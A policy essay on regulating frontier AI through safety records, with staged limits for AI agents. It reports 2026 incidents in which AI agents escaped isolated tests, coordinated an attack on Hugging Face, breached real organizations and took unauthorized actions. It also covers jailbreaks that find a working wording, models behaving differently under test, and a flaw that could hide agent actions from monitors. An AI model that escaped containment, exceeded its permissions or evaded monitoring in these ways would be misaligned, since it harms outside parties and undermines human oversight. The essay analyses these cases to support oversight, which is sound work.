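The amount of experience with frontier AI is usually sufficient. Suppose customers run an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, 10 million times a day. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes 3 million runs without a failure, or about seven hours of use. But showing that fewer than one in a billion fails would take 300 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

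Training a new AI model can change the behavior of the whole system. When it does, the new model needs its own safety record, as the 737 MAX did even though Boeing had changed only part of that aircraft.

Fewer shutdowns make an engine safer, but less frequent misbehavior may not make a new AI model safer, because new models are usually also more capable. If a new model misbehaved half as often as the old one, but each lapse were three times as likely to do serious harm, the risk of serious harm would be 50% higher.

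Growing capability also weakens the usual reason for relaxing rules after years without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, if a disaster is possible, it has the same chance of happening in any year, so each year without one is evidence that it isn't possible. But if a disaster becomes possible only when AI models gain an ability that none has yet, ten years without one are little evidence about the risk from later models.

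People also attack AI systems deliberately. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of forbidden requests, and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of getting through. That person can then publish the wording that worked, and the failure rate may jump suddenly without any change to the model. A low count of past failures may only mean that few people have tried hard to get past the safeguard.

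A model may also behave differently when somebody tests it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of those cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A model might learn similar behavior during training without anyone intending it.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

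According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

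The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, its models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Four of those runs reached the same company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. In the last, a model compromised a third company's application.

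Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them with access. The earliest breach happened in April. When Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in late July, neither had noticed anything.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by agents based on seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

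The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concluded that several cases had come close to causing harm and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it. A second testing organization reported more such cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

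The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Regulators looking for precursors to something worse now have many to examine.

### What the counts can support

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, even though one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, contributed to both.

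Most of the difference between the AISI and Anthropic figures probably comes from what each organization counted. AISI repeated one hard exercise with internet access and counted every unsanctioned action. Anthropic ran a much larger collection of tests and counted only actual break-ins. Anyone who wants to make AI agents look safe or dangerous can pick the more convenient figure, so a rule has to specify which event to count, and under what test conditions, before counting begins.

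The 8% average also covers large differences between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. By the rule of three, 44 runs without an unsanctioned action are still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%.

The interval of 4% to 14% is too narrow because the calculation assumes independent runs. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. The failure at Hugging Face, which involved 700 of 1,200 agents, was closer to one common-cause failure than to 700 separate ones, and it could happen again wherever many copies of one model can communicate.

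AISI's conditions also differed from ordinary use. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. If so, customers see this behavior much less often, although Anthropic is judging its own product.

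But the true rate could also be higher than measured, because some failures go unnoticed. In June, for example, Anthropic could honestly have reported that its tests had never breached a real organization. Reading an agent's transcript doesn't always reveal them either, as noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

The incidents also suggest that good and bad behavior in tests can both be misleading. People usually fear that a model will behave better when it detects a test, but Mythos 5 behaved worse because it wrongly concluded that it was in one. In its written reasoning, it first recognized that publishing the harmful software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

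### What carries over to the next model

Regulators can partly avoid this problem by keeping a record of the safeguards as well as the model. A network control that blocks every unapproved connection does the same job whichever model is behind it, and engineers can improve it for years. Monitoring agents as they work and having staff practice shutting them down can also carry over between models and improve over time. AISI now thinks containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

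A safeguard's record still depends on the strength of the models that have tried to get past it. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw that nobody had known about. After another of its models gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found more unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Such tests are a good way to update an old safeguard's record, and a regulator could require them whenever a stronger model arrives.

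Regulators can also relax some rules for older models as defenses improve. Once software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, that model is much less useful to an attacker. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment improve more slowly than software.

A model's age alone is weak evidence of whether it is safe. Of the three Anthropic models that breached real systems, the oldest, Opus 4.7, was the only one that kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. The newest stopped when it realized this. Anthropic sees a possible sign of improvement but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A regulator should therefore loosen the rules for an old model only after checking that people can now defend against what it does, not merely because a newer model exists.

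The duty to protect a model's weights should be the last rule regulators lift, because they cannot restore that protection once a developer has published the weights.

### How European and state laws can change

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that may pose what it calls systemic risk. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission amend that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

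The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the current limits on this power. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either can revoke it at any time. Each change must also wait three months for objections, which Parliament or the Council can extend by another three. Six months may be as long as a model stays at the frontier, but it is much faster than passing a new law, which California would have needed to change the dollar threshold in SB 1047.

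The 2024 text also includes a way to lift the systemic-risk designation from a single model. If the Commission designated the model individually, its developer can request a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. This comes close to freeing older models from the rules as defenses improve.

Neither power depends on a safety record. The Commission can raise the threshold because the state of the art has advanced, which doesn't show that the models that drop below it are safe. The Act's main review is also slow. Under the original timetable, the Commission checks the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but it need not report on the whole Act until August 2029. If developers replace their best models every six months, they will by then have gone through ten generations since the Act entered into force.

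The largest change so far, the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, was a response to missing paperwork. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by 12 months to August 2, 2028. The guide says nothing already in force was rolled back. The duties on frontier models therefore remained.

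The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Delaying a rule is reasonable when companies can't find out how to comply. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to allow another delay.

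Politics also played a part. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser mention reports that the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen the Act. They nevertheless defend changing AI rules as people learn more, and warn that legislators are reluctant to reopen a law after a hard-won political agreement. With the Omnibus, European legislators overcame that reluctance in less than a year, though evidence about harm had little to do with the delays.

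Evidence of harm did lead legislators to tighten the law. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. People were already using such systems widely, so legislators could see the damage, which they seldom can with a tail risk.

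The Commission has begun collecting evidence about frontier models. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information on their safety, security and monitoring. It can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has much of what planned adaptation requires, with these powers and a threshold it can adjust, but it still hasn't said what result would make it loosen or tighten the rules.

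American states have less room to adjust. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The recommendations could help legislators keep up with the technology if they find time to act on them. New York's law is not yet in force, so it has produced no experience to learn from.

### Pledges and pauses by the companies

Companies can change their own rules much faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published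 safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public may face much the same danger from less careful developers. But the company changed its pledge in response to competition, not evidence that its models had become safer. The pledge now lapses in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same point would remove most of the objection based on competition, at least among the countries that enforced it.

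After the July incidents, the companies tightened their practices without waiting for a law. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a narrower pause, lasting several weeks, in its riskier training environments.

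According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models, then resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked.

OpenAI acted faster than the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash. But nobody had set in advance what would start a pause or what evidence would end it, and OpenAI decided both. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organizations had not verified this, and training had already been running for three weeks.

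### Limits that move with time or with estimated risk

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online essay, proposes the same annual schedule for every developer. A regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run every January 1. Developers would register their plans beforehand, including the results that would make them stop. The regulator would treat all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived together, test them, and approve the safe ones on December 31. If none passed, the regulator would delay the next increase. Models two or three generations old would need no oversight.

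The shared calendar would reduce the pressure to rush, because a developer who finished in February would gain nothing over one who finished in June. It would also give researchers a year to study each generation before the next. But the plan depends on progress being smooth enough for tests designed around one generation to work on the next. Its measure of size also misses other sources of progress. The essay acknowledges that developers can improve a model after training, and a reader objected that better algorithms could make small models dangerous.

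A rough calculation supports that objection. Suppose the size limit triples each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A developer could then use today's algorithms to train a new model at the size allowed two years ago. That model would match last year's best models rather than those of two years ago, and nobody would check it. The exemption would be safer if it covered only the specific old models that the regulator had tested.

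The essay also leaves approved models with few restrictions and describes no way to withdraw an approval. Another reader feared that a regulator would never approve a very capable model, because every such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. Both problems come from putting nearly all the scrutiny into a single decision at the end of the year.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose adjusting limits continuously. Their system predicts how an AI will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. It attributes discrepancies to the data, the hardware or the model, and updates its estimate of the risk from each. Each component has a risk budget, and the system automatically restricts a component to keep its estimated risk within budget.

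Banerjee and Raju prove that the method keeps risk within budget under stated assumptions, and illustrate it with an example. They define risk as expected harm, but their system never observes harm directly and must infer risk from behavior. That could work well for faults that show up often, such as a medical system becoming less accurate as its patients change. It is much less useful for a catastrophe with no visible early signs, or for a model that behaves well while somebody is watching.

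### A staged rule for AI agents

The FAA's approach could still work for some of the risk from AI agents, because unsanctioned actions are common enough to count. A regulator could define a failure as any action against an outside person or system that nobody has authorized, whether or not it does harm. Attempts to leave a sealed test would count too. The steps might look like this:

| Step | What agents may do | Most runs allowed | Clean runs needed for the next step |
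|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work in a sealed network, kept apart from each other | 1,000 a week | 3,000, to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
| 2 | Read approved websites | 10,000 a week | 30,000, to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | Act on systems whose owners have agreed, with a person approving payments, new accounts and published code | 100,000 a week | 300,000, to show fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
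| 4 | Act on the open internet, with continued monitoring | 1 million a week | None, but the limit rises only as the clean record grows |

With these illustrative numbers, an agent that has just reached step 2 might still fail once in 1,000 runs, so 10,000 runs a week could bring up to about ten failures. The same is true at steps 3 and 4, because the limit on runs rises tenfold each time the evidence improves tenfold. This assumes that agents behave no worse when given more freedom, which is why the regulator would start a fresh count at every step.

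Each step takes at least three weeks, so a new model could reach the open internet after nine weeks. A model that fails at AISI's average rate of 8% would almost certainly fail within the first hundred runs. A model that fails once in 30,000 runs on average fails a third as often as step 2 allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. The regulator could instead require about 47,000 runs and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence.

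The runs would have to resemble real use, with the same tools, filters and instructions that customers have. They should include some tasks that nobody can complete by permitted means. An independent evaluator would plant fake failures to find out how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch only half, 30,000 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000.

The evaluator would also have to count every attempt. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-run test by luck. If a developer tried 20 slightly different versions of such a model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

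The rule should include the withdrawal conditions from the start. If agents exceeded the failure rate allowed at their current step, they would go back a step within a day, and the developer would have to find the cause before trying again. Every copy of the model would go back to step 1 if an agent tried to deceive a person or hide from the monitors, or if there were any sign of agents coordinating without permission. If monitoring stopped working, the runs would stop.

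Any newly trained model would start at step 1, while customers kept using the old one at whatever step it had reached. Existing safeguards would keep their record once evaluators had used the new model to attack them. If a developer added a tool or weakened a filter, the agents would repeat the steps that the change affected. The EU already has to make a similar distinction, because under the Omnibus a high-risk system sold before the new deadlines stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

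Even step 1 is not entirely safe. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI thought was isolated, so step 1 in the table includes a limit on the number of runs and a requirement to keep agents apart. A developer would have to show that the sealed network can contain a powerful agent before running even one inside it.

This rule counts unsanctioned actions, not catastrophes. Suppose agents at step 4 have ten failures a week. If one failure in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, there would be one about every 19 years; at one in 1,000, there would be one about every two years. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it probably rises as models become more capable. The count also wouldn't show whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because the person giving the instructions would have authorized every step.

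The regulator would therefore need separate tests of what each model can do, and safeguards that stay strict even after a clean record. If a model could cause mass casualties with its filters off, the regulator might keep agents built on it at step 3 however well they had behaved, and require the developer to keep the model's weights secret.
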